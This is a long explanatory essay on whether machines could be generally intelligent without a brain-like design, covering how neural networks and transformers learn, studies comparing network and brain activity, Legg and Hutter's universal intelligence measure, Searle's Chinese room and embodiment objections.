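# General intelligence without a brain-like design, in systems that are hard to understand

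## The question and the terms it uses

General intelligence is the ability to do most of the cognitive tasks that a person can do, including unfamiliar ones. Humans are the only undisputed example, and their intelligence depends on their brains, so philosophers and computer scientists have long asked whether a machine would need a brain-like design to have the same ability. They also ask whether people can build, test and trust such a machine when nobody fully understands how it works.

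Large language models have made both questions practical. A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Today's models use an architecture called the transformer. An architecture is the fixed plan of a system's parts and connections, as opposed to what the system learns in training. A transformer has no cells or body, and shares little with a brain beyond having many simple units in a network. Yet GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can lay out a printed circuit board and fill in a draft tax return from a wage statement, according to Fried (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. It also helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. The companies that make such models cannot fully explain how they work, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported the same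 week in *Behind the Curtain*. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, borrows a colleague's phrase to describe these systems as "grown more than they are built".

### Four separate claims

People arguing about this subject tend to conflate four claims. The first is that a generally intelligent machine without a brain-like design is possible, meaning that neither logic nor physics rules it out. The second is that people can build one without a theory of how it works. The third is that people could recognise that such a machine was intelligent, and the fourth is that they could reasonably rely on it.

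A person can accept any one of these and reject the next. Some people grant that a thinking machine is possible but deny that anyone will build one without a theory of how thinking works, just as somebody in 1900 could have granted that a Moon rocket was possible but denied that anyone would build one without a theory of orbits. Others accept that engineers can build such a system without understanding it but doubt that test results would reveal it. The AI researcher François Chollet has argued, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarizes his view, that benchmarks measure skill, and that a system with enough training data can acquire skill without any general ability to reason. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the abilities it tracks are getting harder to measure as they grow. Amodei expected systems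 equal to a whole country of geniuses as early as 2026 or 2027, but did not accept that they could be trusted without being understood, and considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work.

Not every claim depends on the one before it, though. Building the machine would prove that it was possible, but people can trust a system that lacks general intelligence, as they do pocket calculators.

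### How a neural network computes and learns

A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and training sets the weights. The idea began as a theory of the brain. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943 treating each nerve cell as a logic device that is either on or off. They argued that a network of such devices could perform simple calculations with true and false statements. Units in modern networks pass on graded numbers rather than just on or off.

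Two weights are enough to show the principle. A number x comes in. A middle unit multiplies it by a weight a and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. An output unit then multiplies what it receives by a weight b. In symbols:

h = max(0, a × x)
y = b × h

Suppose the network should output 3 when the input is 2, and the weights start at a = 0.5 and b = 1. The middle unit and the output both come out as 1, so the output is too low by 2. Training needs a single number for how wrong the network is. A common choice is the squared error, (y − 3)², which here is 4.

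Gradient descent reduces this number. For each weight, it computes a slope, which is the rate at which the error would change if that weight alone went up a little. The slope is 2(y − 3) × h = −4 for b and 2(y − 3) × b × x = −8 for a. Both slopes are negative, so raising either weight would reduce the error, and raising a would reduce it twice as fast. Gradient descent then moves each weight against its slope by a small fraction of the slope's size, say 0.05, which adds 0.4 to a and 0.2 to b. It repeats these steps from the new weights.

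| Round | a | b | Output for input 2 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| After one step | 0.90 | 1.20 | 2.16 | 0.71 |
| After two steps | 1.10 | 1.35 | 2.98 | 0.0005 |

The training procedure produced the weights 1.10 and 1.35 without anyone choosing them. Any two positive weights whose product is 1.5 would work, and the procedure would have reached another pair from a different starting point. The trained network also gives about 5.95 for an input of 4, so it seems to have learned the rule "one and a half times the input". But the middle unit cuts off everything below zero, so an input of −2 gives 0 instead of −3, an error that someone who tried only positive numbers would never find.

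The cut-off allows a large enough network to approximate very complicated relationships. Without it, two multiplications in a row would amount to one, and further layers of units would add nothing. A deep network has many layers, and a large language model has billions of weights, but training still consists of repeatedly computing an error, finding its slope for every weight, and taking a small step. For a language model, the error depends on how much probability the network gave to the word that came next in a piece of text. Engineers write that objective, but they do not write the methods by which the network comes to meet it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with older programs, whose rules people wrote by hand.

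In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network built around attention, which lets each word draw on the words before it. The program first turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers. From each list it computes three more, called a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of itself and every earlier token by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. It converts these scores into proportions that sum to one, blends the values in those proportions, and adds the result to the token's own list. In "The ladder slipped because it was wet", the token "it" might take 0.7 of its blend from "ladder" and very little from "because". The weights that produce queries and keys stay fixed once training ends, but the program recalculates the proportions for each text, so the same network can link different words in different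 sentences. A small ordinary network then processes each token's list, and the two operations alternate through many layers. After the last layer, the program computes a probability for every possible next token, chooses one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A system is opaque when people do not know, or cannot grasp, the facts that explain its outputs. An opaque system can still be open to inspection. Henry (2026) points out in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* that anyone who has a model's weights can read its internal state layer by layer. The difficulty is understanding what they read.

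### Three levels of description

Whether such a network resembles a brain depends on what one compares. The usual way to separate the possible comparisons comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision. Marr (1982) held that completely understanding an information-processing device requires describing it at three levels: the problem it solves, the method it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the method. The method includes a choice of how to represent the information. For example, the number thirty-seven can be written as 37, XXXVII or, in binary, 100101, and long multiplication is much harder with Roman numerals.

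Addition makes the levels easy to see. Here are three ways of adding 37 and 25:

| Level | Person with a pencil | Abacus | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solved | Find the sum | Find the sum | Find the sum |
| Method | Decimal digits: 7 and 5 make 12, write 2, carry 1; then 3, 2 and 1 make 6 | Decimal digits as beads: clear ten from the units rod and add one bead to the tens rod | Binary digits: add 100101 and 11001, carrying whenever a column reaches two, to get 111110 |
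| Physical parts | Nerve cells, hand, pencil, paper | Beads and rods, and somebody to move them | Transistors and wires |

The person and the abacus use nearly the same method in different materials. The chip uses a different method, and all three arrive at 62. Marr's own example was a supermarket cash register, and one of his questions was why the machine adds rather than, say, multiplies. Shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that neither the order of the goods nor splitting them into two piles changes the total, and that a refund cancels a purchase. Together these expectations define addition, so we can explain why the machine adds without opening it.

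On Marr's account, the levels are connected, but only loosely. Two engineers once built a computer from wooden construction toys, and it played unbeatable noughts and crosses, so the same method can work in very different materials. Still, some methods suit a given material better than others. A brain has roughly ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, which suits it to doing many things at once, while a conventional chip has about as many connections as switching elements and often does better working one step at a time.

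Ku and colleagues apply the scheme to language models, where the problem is predicting the next token, the method is whatever training has produced, and the parts are weights and units. The problem alone is enough to predict that a system trained on it should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that ought to be irrelevant. GPT-4, a 2023 model, showed this pattern when researchers asked it to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

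Marr called the top level "computational", which is confusing because most people would call the method the computation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a work on machine consciousness, objects that the physical level lumps together a system's causal structure, the functions that serve a living organism, and the organism's ties to its environment. Marr's original three levels are mostly enough for questions about ability rather than experience.

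They also give "brain-like" a usable meaning. A system can resemble a brain in the task it solves, in its method or in its physical parts, and the word is close to empty until the speaker has named which. By method, the main designs fall roughly on one scale:

- Whole brain emulation is the nearest to a brain. It would be software that copies a particular brain's cells and connections closely enough to reproduce what that brain does. Nobody has done this for a human being, and a wiring diagram alone would not be enough. Biologists have had the complete diagram for a worm with 302 nerve cells since the 1980s, Henry notes, and still argue about what it does.
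- Spiking networks have units that send brief pulses, as nerve cells do, but copy no individual brain. Researchers also build other models around the known wiring of brain circuits. Hodžić, in *Computational model discovers new types of neurons hidden in decade-old dataset*, describes one that learned to sort dot patterns. Some of its model neurons went on predicting the wrong answer as it improved, and the researchers then found the same signal in old recordings from monkeys.
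- Deep networks, transformers among them, keep the units and weighted connections and drop most of the biology.
- Hand-written symbolic programs, at the far end, follow explicit rules that a person composed. In the 1970s David Waltz catalogued the ways in which the edges of solid blocks can meet, and a program used the catalogue to interpret line drawings. It worked well on blocks. Marr records that the hope of extending such solutions to richer scenes came to nothing.

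The order changes at the other levels. The four hardly differ in their physical parts, since all of them, even an emulation, can run on ordinary silicon chips. A transformer that drafts contracts is closer to a person than a spiking network that sorts dots is, in terms of the range of tasks each handles.

### Where general intelligence is vague

The definition "most of the cognitive tasks that a person can do, unfamiliar ones included" is vague in several places. "Most" is a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's five levels of generality. The definition corresponds to the fourth level, success across the majority of human task domains, but not to the fifth, which requires success across all of them. There is no agreed list of domains from which to count a majority.

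"A person" is an even less precise standard, because people differ enormously in ability, schooling and the tools they have. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison with no place in a theoretical definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to make the standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI) precise by using a well-educated adult. It divides that adult's mind into ten abilities taken from the psychology of intelligence testing, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and each counts for 10% of the score. In October 2025, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, then new, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Without that ability, GPT-5's score would be 63%, so the result depends partly on which abilities the test includes and how it weights them.

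The word "cognitive" excludes physical skill. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude it deliberately because they want to measure the mind, not its motors and sensors. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes such definitions for leaving out tasks such as walking, and doubts that human thinking is general. OpenAI's charter defines general intelligence without referring to the mind, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". A system might meet that standard and still fail at many things people do without pay.

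Test conditions also matter, even when the task is unfamiliar. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts an AI system into a small, unfamiliar game with no instructions. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, the same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the standard rules, which erase that reasoning after every move. The definition doesn't specify which score to use, though a person taking the test would expect to remember the last move.

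The term is vague but not useless, since a chess program clearly lacks general intelligence and an ordinary adult clearly has it. It is harder to apply to systems between the two, which helps explain how OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, could call AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, only days before the company's president said that it had probably arrived.

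## How today's AI systems differ from brains, and where they resemble them

AI and neuroscience were closely linked from the start. John von Neumann's 49-page report of 1945, which set out the design of the modern digital computer, cited only McCulloch and Pitts's theory of nerve cells, as The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* recounts. In the 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built a learning machine from units similar to those in McCulloch and Pitts's theory. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel then found that many cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to an edge in one small patch of the scene. Their work inspired the convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights to every patch of an image.

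The transformer owes more to hardware than to the brain. Its attention step suits graphics chips, which do many multiplications at once. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who wants AI to borrow more from biology, told Middlebrooks (2024) that transformers are almost a counter-example to the successes of such borrowing, because they have little in common with anything he expects to find in a brain.

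In an interview with The Transmitter, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), David Sussillo describes how neuroscience and AI have diverged, a split he watched during almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs and in an academic post at Stanford. The magazine's summary is that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still have something to teach AI in the long term. *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), a citation analysis in The Transmitter, found a real and growing connection between the fields, though the magazine also calls it narrow and mostly limited to tools. One published reply objected that citations miss the ideas people brought with them when they moved between the fields.

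### Parts, learning and energy

An artificial unit adds up its inputs and outputs a number. A nerve cell sends brief electrical pulses whose timing can carry information, and its branches partly process incoming signals before they reach the cell body. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells of many types. Artificial networks lack that diversity, as Quanta Magazine notes, and a transformer repeats a few kinds of unit throughout.

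While a transformer processes a token, signals run one way, from the first layer to the last. In a brain, the visual areas send signals back as well as forward, and cells within an area excite and inhibit one another in loops. A transformer's one large loop is outside the network, where a program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again. Unlike a brain, which stays active in the dark and in sleep, the network is active only when the program runs it, so it has no sense of passing time.

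The two-weight network described earlier shows how learning differs between today's AI systems and brains. The slope for the weight a was 2(y − 3) × b × x, so to adjust a, the training procedure needs the error at the output and also b, the strength of a different connection further along. Backpropagation works out such slopes for every layer, starting from the error and moving backwards. A synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, has no obvious way to obtain the output error or the strengths of later connections. As far as neuroscientists can tell, it changes mostly in response to the activity of the two cells it joins, and sometimes to a chemical such as dopamine that reaches many synapses at once. A purely local rule might raise a whenever x and h are both active, whether the output was too low or too high. Several researchers have proposed brain circuits that could approximate backpropagation.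 According to Science and Culture Today's *What Makes a Mind?* (2026), Gaurav Suri and James McClelland hold in their 2025 book *The Emergent Mind* that the brain cannot use backpropagation itself.

Suri and McClelland also put the amount of text used to train current AI systems at about 100,000 times what one human being comes across in a whole life. Language researchers treat 100 million words as a realistic amount for a developing child. Even if a person encountered only that many in a lifetime, the training text would amount to ten trillion words. The comparison leaves out everything a child sees, hears and touches, and whatever evolution has built into the brain, so it doesn't prove that brains extract 100,000 times as much from each word. Suri and McClelland call the efficiency of human learning a mystery.

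A brain runs on about 20 watts. Semafor's *Now hiring neuroscientists for AI* reports that AI hardware can match the brain's number of operations per second, but only by using far more power. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, draws up to 700 watts, so in seven months of continuous work it can use as much energy as a brain does in twenty years. Companies train large models on thousands of such chips. The gap narrows after training, because one model can serve millions of people.

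Most language models also have no body. In The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar*, neuroscientists argue that the body inevitably shapes what a brain does, through feedback from movement and the mechanics of the limbs. A stretched tendon, for instance, returns energy at each stride without instruction from the brain. *Using Embodied Agents to Reverse-Engineer Natural Intelligence* (Nayebi, 2026) lists adaptive control of movement among the animal abilities that engineers have yet to reproduce in AI agents.

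Nayebi's list also includes lifelong learning. A brain's synapses keep changing throughout its life. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it retains what it learns in a conversation only while the text, or a stored note about it, is still in its input. Engineers can resume training, but this is a separate, expensive process, and the new material can damage what the network learned before. Whether any of these missing features affects ability is a separate question.

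### How a brain similarity score works

Two systems with different parts may still use similar methods. To study whether they do, researchers compute a brain similarity score, which measures how well a network's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity for the same input. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-scanning studies of language models and found that 22 used some version of the following procedure.

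1. Researchers show a person or animal a set of images, or play a story, and record the response. They may use electrodes, which pick up the pulses of nearby cells. They may instead use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, or magnetoencephalography (MEG), which picks up magnetic fields outside the head.
2. They give the same images or words to the network and save the activity of the units in one layer.
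3. They set some of the data aside. On the rest, they fit a linear formula that multiplies each unit's activity by a number and adds up the results to predict the recorded response. The fitting procedure chooses the numbers that make the squared errors smallest, usually with a penalty on large numbers so that the formula does not simply memorize noise.
4. They apply the formula to the data they set aside and compute the correlation between the predicted and the recorded responses. They often repeat this with different portions held out, and with different layers.

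Suppose there is only one unit and one nerve cell. On four images, the unit's activity is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the cell fires 5, 3, 11 and 9 times a second. The best-fitting line is: firing rate = 2 + 2 × activity. Here is how that line does on four new images:

| Unit's activity | Predicted firing rate | Recorded firing rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 12 | 13 |

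The correlation between the last two columns is 0.90, so the unit accounts for 81% of the variation in the cell's firing (0.90 squared). Holding images back matters because a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers could fit almost any recording used to set those numbers.

Even a very high score would not prove that the network and the brain use the same method. The person with a pencil and the chip in the earlier example add by different methods, yet either one's answers would perfectly predict the other's. The fitting step is also a problem, because a large network has thousands of units and the formula can pick out a combination that matches the nerve cell's activity while ignoring everything else the network is doing.

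Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University in Canada compared artificial neural networks with recordings from 288 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques. This region is important for recognizing objects, and the animals were telling apart ten kinds of object in 1,320 images. The networks predicted the neurons' responses reasonably well, according to *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente do cérebro* (2026), a report in the Brazilian magazine Exame. But when Muzellec and Kar ran the prediction backwards, from neurons to network, many of the network's features had no counterpart in the recordings. The limited sample of neurons is a less likely explanation for this, because each monkey's recordings could be used to predict the other's.

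Enlarging a network, or optimizing it for a single task, also improved the usual score and worsened the reverse one. So a network can get better at predicting brain activity while a growing share of its own activity has no counterpart in the brain. The shared part still matters, because the features that corresponded best to neurons also best predicted how people and monkeys performed.

### Vision: likeness that rose and then fell

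In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet named the objects in photographs much more accurately than earlier programs. A year later, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that units in networks trained for such tasks responded to images much as neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex do. For some years, networks that recognized objects better also predicted neurons' responses better, and vision scientists hoped that progress in engineering would also explain the visual system.

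Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, show that this relationship has reversed. They plotted networks' similarity scores against their accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Similarity rose with accuracy until accuracy reached about 70%, when the best networks accounted for roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. As accuracy rose further, similarity fell.

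Many laboratories submit networks to that public leaderboard, sometimes under pseudonyms, so the trend might have reflected how the networks were prepared. Linsley and colleagues therefore tested hundreds of networks from a standard library against recordings of neurons in monkeys looking at different parts of natural scenes. They also compared the networks' accuracy with people's on a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels per picture. The accuracy of 111 networks matched that of people, and four networks exceeded it. As accuracy increased, similarity to the monkey neurons again rose and then fell. EVA-02, a 2023 network that was more accurate than the human participants, resembled the neurons no more closely than MobileNetV3, from 2019.

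They then looked for design choices that could explain the change. Among the less accurate networks, higher accuracy and more training data were associated with greater similarity. Among the more accurate ones, none of the factors they measured explained the differences. These factors included the number of layers or weights, the type of architecture and the variety of training data.

Part of the explanation may be that the networks rely on different parts of a picture than people do. Linsley and colleagues had built an online game in which people highlight the parts of a picture that help to identify the object. The maps made from the players' highlights agreed closely with one another. For each network, the researchers mapped how strongly each pixel affected the network's decision, then correlated that map with the human ones. The best network captured about half of the variation in the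 human maps, and networks that identified objects more accurately did much worse. Some were using background textures, or labels and watermarks in the photographs.

Those maps show which parts of an image a network is sensitive to, but they don't show what it computes there. The researchers also trained networks to recognize objects while keeping their maps close to the human ones, a method they call harmonization. The harmonized networks made more human-like decisions and better predicted the activity of the monkey neurons. This counts against the idea that artificial networks are incapable of seeing in a more human way. It also shows that higher accuracy alone no longer makes them do so.

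### Language: likeness that grows with size, mostly

Studies of language have found something closer to the opposite. In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) compared MEG recordings of three people, who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks, with the activity of 22 language models given the same text. They used a linear fit to predict the models' activity from the brain recordings. Muzellec and Kar found vision networks hard to predict in this direction, but Raugel and colleagues first reduced each layer to 50 summary measures. They also tested whether the models' early layers match early brain activity and their later layers match later activity.

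The deeper a language model's layer, the later the moment at which it best matches brain activity. Across nine models, the correlation between depth and timing averaged 0.99. Untrained versions of the models showed no such order. Two of the nine had architectures other than a standard transformer and still showed the order, so attention alone cannot be the cause. Within a family of eight models that differed only in size, the correlation rose from 0.44, which could have been chance, at 14 million weights to 0.96 at 12 billion. More context also raised the correlation, which for one model was 0.19 when it received each word alone and 0.93 when it received a thousand words. Both effects levelled off, and the models' overall similarity to the brain followed the same pattern.

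Three listeners is a small sample, and processing words in the same order as a brain doesn't mean the models use the same method. But nobody designed these models to follow that order, and training on text was enough to produce it.

López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to resemble brains more, but some of the studies they review complicate this. Larger models have more units per layer, which gives the linear formula more inputs. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the benefit of size shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words was almost as similar to the brain as models trained on billions. Training a language model on far more text than a child encounters therefore seems to make it more capable without making it much more similar to the brain.

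The likeness also varies with the kind of meaning. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, asked 20 people and five language models to rate 766 Chinese words on ten dimensions, including space, causality and emotion. They then used the ratings to predict how closely the brain activity of 22 listeners followed that of a person telling stories. Larger models' ratings were closer to people's, but the models' size ranking, which relied on outside estimates, explained only about 16% of the variation in closeness. The largest gaps were in animacy (how far a word suggests something alive), emotion and socialness, and for the first two, agreement did not reliably improve with size. Hong and colleagues compared the models' answers rather than their internal activity, so the result is more about what the models know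 about words than how they process them.

### Why vision and language might differ

One possible explanation is the training material. People write text for other people, so it reflects human categories and ideas of what is worth mentioning. A photograph contains whatever was in front of the camera, and a network can use a watermark to guess its label. This would also fit the gaps that Hong and colleagues found, if people learn about feelings and company largely by living with others and write down only part of what they learn. But it can't be the full explanation, because Linsley and colleagues included networks trained on pictures paired with written descriptions, and these did not stand out among the more accurate networks.

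Language models may also be at an earlier point on the same curve. Vision networks became less brain-like only as they approached or passed human accuracy. The largest model in Raugel and colleagues' controlled comparison had 12 billion weights, far fewer than the strongest systems have, and its scores were already levelling off.

The vision and language results also come from different instruments. Electrodes in monkeys, used for vision, record small groups of cells. MEG and fMRI, used for language, combine the activity of many thousands of cells, which can hide differences that electrodes would show. Testing this would require comparing much larger models with electrode recordings from people listening to speech, which surgeons can sometimes make in patients with epilepsy. For now, the evidence for the decline in vision is stronger than the evidence for the growing likeness in language,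 because the decline appears in several datasets and holds when researchers measure accuracy differently.

### The dispute over models that predict the brain

All these networks learned from pictures or text, but researchers are now training networks directly on brain recordings, hoping that predictions will keep improving with more data as they did for language models. One such model learned from recordings of about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice and can predict responses in new mice, according to The Transmitter. Meta's TRIBE v2, released in March 2026, was trained on more than 1,000 hours of fMRI scans and predicts human fMRI responses to sights, sounds and language.

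In November 2026 the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated the value of AI models that predict brain activity in *The Journal of Neuroscience*. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), they asked whether a model that makes good predictions also helps explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation must include the body. Tens of millions of dollars depend on the answer, and Meta, Stanford and Neuralink are among those building the models.

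The models predict well because neurons in a population tend to be active in collective patterns that are similar from one animal to another and often across related tasks. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* argues that a network trained on many pooled recordings can learn what they have in common, so its success isn't just an accident of one dataset. Neuroscientists can also run experiments on a network that no one could run on a person, such as switching off any unit and repeating the same trial a thousand times. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, recommends adjusting AI models to resemble brains more closely and then using them for such experiments, much as biologists use fruit flies.

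The Transmitter's *Trading places*, by contrast, argues that prediction cannot fully replace explanation, and that explaining an artificial network is difficult in the same ways as explaining a brain. Researchers could make an accurate copy that they understood no better than the original. Muzellec and Kar's result supports this worry somewhat, because it shows that much of a network that predicts a brain well can be irrelevant to that brain. But their networks were trained on images, and a network trained on neural activity might contain less that is irrelevant. One way to find out would be to run their reverse test on the new models.

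### Where "unlike the brain" is true

Today's AI systems differ from brains in their physical parts, how they learn, and how much text and power they need. Most also lack a body and stop learning when training ends. Hardly anyone in the field disputes these differences, though engineering could change some of them.

Today's AI systems use different methods from the brain for some abilities, but for others this is doubtful. The most accurate vision networks recognize objects partly in ways that people and monkeys don't. Language models go through stages that match the order of activity in a listener's brain, at least as far as MEG can show, even though they run on silicon chips and use a learning rule that brains probably cannot use.

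## The argument that general intelligence does not depend on the brain's design

Many philosophers and computer scientists think that none of these differences from the brain rules out general intelligence in a machine. Their usual argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence is a matter of what a system can do.
2. What a system can do depends only on the function it computes, meaning the rule that pairs each input with an output.
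3. Many different designs can compute the same function.
4. Therefore, general intelligence does not require any one design, including the brain's.

The conclusion is only that another design is possible. People might never find one, and all the designs that work might have some part in common. The third premise also has to hold for the functions that general intelligence involves. If many designs could do arithmetic but only brains could do everything else, the conclusion would not follow.

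### Defining intelligence by performance

The best-known formal version of the first premise comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They compared definitions of human intelligence, most of them from psychologists, and summarized what these had in common as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

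The symbols mean the following:

- π (pi) is the agent. It is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game. It takes the same history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
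- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ (sigma) means "add up", and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's final score.

The environments need weights because E is infinite, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would count as wrong on an intelligence test.

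In each of two toy games, the player presses a left or right button five times, and the first press never earns a reward. In the steady game, each later press earns a reward of 1/4 if it is on the left. In the switching game, each later press earns 1/4 if it differs from the press before. Suppose the shortest program is 3 bits long for the steady game and 5 bits long for the switching game, which gives the games weights of 1/8 and 1/32.

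| Player | Reward in steady game | Reward in switching game | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Alternates, starting with left | 0.5 | 1 | 0.094 |
| Presses left twice, then stays on the left if the second press paid and alternates if it did not | 1 | 0.75 | 0.148 |

The third player wins because it adapts, even though it loses a little in the switching game while finding out which game it is in. The calculation doesn't include what the player is made of or how it chooses a button, so a person, a pigeon and an electronic circuit that made the same presses would get the same score. Legg and Hutter point out that their definition puts no limits on an agent's internal workings, and Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, calls the definition "implementation-agnostic".

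The formula is a poor practical test because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a test from it is not straightforward. The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the focus on performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Swapping the two weights in the toy case would change the ranking, putting the alternating player first with 0.141 to the adaptive player's 0.125. However, the calculation would leave out the player's mechanism whatever weights were chosen.

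Chollet proposes instead to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills from little experience, an alternative Bakshi also discusses. Testers would then need to know what the system had learned beforehand as well as how it performed on the test, but they still wouldn't need to know its design.

If general intelligence is the ability to do most of the cognitive tasks a person can do, the first premise is true by definition. People who reject it usually mean something else by general intelligence, such as understanding or consciousness.

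### The Chinese room

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room with a computer program written out in English, paper and filing cabinets. People outside push questions in Chinese under the door. Searle knows no Chinese, but he follows the program by hand, matching symbols to symbols, and pushes out answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running the program would do, yet understands none of the conversation. Searle concluded that the computer wouldn't understand it either, and that running a program is never enough to produce understanding.

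A common reply is that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize the program and do all the work in his head, so that he was the whole system, and still not understand a word of Chinese. Critics think this assumes its conclusion, because a person who had memorized such a program might contain a second, Chinese-speaking mind that their original mind knew nothing about. The dispute has lasted more than forty years, partly because the two sides have no agreed test for understanding.

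In the story, Searle assumes that the program answers as well as a native speaker, and he denies only that this ability brings understanding. If his argument works, a machine could do everything a person can do and understand nothing. This is compatible with all three premises as long as "intelligence" means ability.

Searle's position, biological naturalism, is that processes in the brain cause mental states, and that a machine would need the same causal powers to have them. He left open whether something other than a brain could have those powers, and compared a conscious machine to an artificial heart. He also argued that a computer model of consciousness isn't conscious, just as a computer model of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. This comparison is less convincing for ability. A simulated calculator really adds, because a calculator's output is information, and a simulated chess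 player really wins games. Planning a journey or proving a theorem is closer to adding than to a rainstorm, because the result is also information.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that Searle never explained why the brain's chemistry should matter. Fodor found it easier to see how a thinker's contact with trees could make a thought be about a tree than how being made of hydrocarbons could.

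### Time, bodies and changing surroundings

The second premise needs a correction, because a function pairs inputs with outputs but doesn't specify how long the work takes. A program that took a thousand years over each move might choose the same moves as a chess grandmaster but couldn't play in a tournament. A system's abilities therefore depend on how soon it produces its outputs as well as which outputs it produces. With a time limit, fewer designs qualify, and the physical parts matter again because some suit a given method better than others. But the time limit only requires speed, and systems other than brains can be fast too. A nerve cell fires at most several hundred times a second, while a transistor can switch billions of times.

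Other critics say the premise ignores the body. General intelligence as defined here doesn't include physical skills, but these critics hold that cognition itself depends on bodily experience. Bakshi cites George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's view that people build abstract concepts out of physical ones, as when they talk of prices rising. A related worry is Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would go from one unknown symbol to another, and a program that has only received text may be in the same position.

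Hong and colleagues found gaps between language models and people on emotion and socialness, which gives the objection some support. But language models can draft contracts and fill in tax forms without a body, so either much cognitive work doesn't need bodily experience, or text conveys enough of it. And if a machine turned out to need a body, engineers could connect a network to cameras and limbs without making the network any more like a brain.

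Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that intelligence is a product of the whole human organism in its natural and social surroundings, and that no mathematical model can capture such a system. Their main reason is that the system's behaviour is non-ergodic, which means roughly that one long history need not resemble the average over many possible histories.

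Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from economics, a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal chances. Someone who starts with £100 and plays twice ends with £225, £90, £90 or £36, each equally likely. The average of £110.25 makes the gamble look attractive, but a player with one win and one loss is down to £90, and almost everyone who keeps playing loses nearly everything. Landgrebe and Smith think that machine learning involves a similar mistake about human life, because it minimizes average error on past data on the assumption that the future will resemble them. When the process that produces the data keeps changing, low error in the past doesn't guarantee low error in the future.

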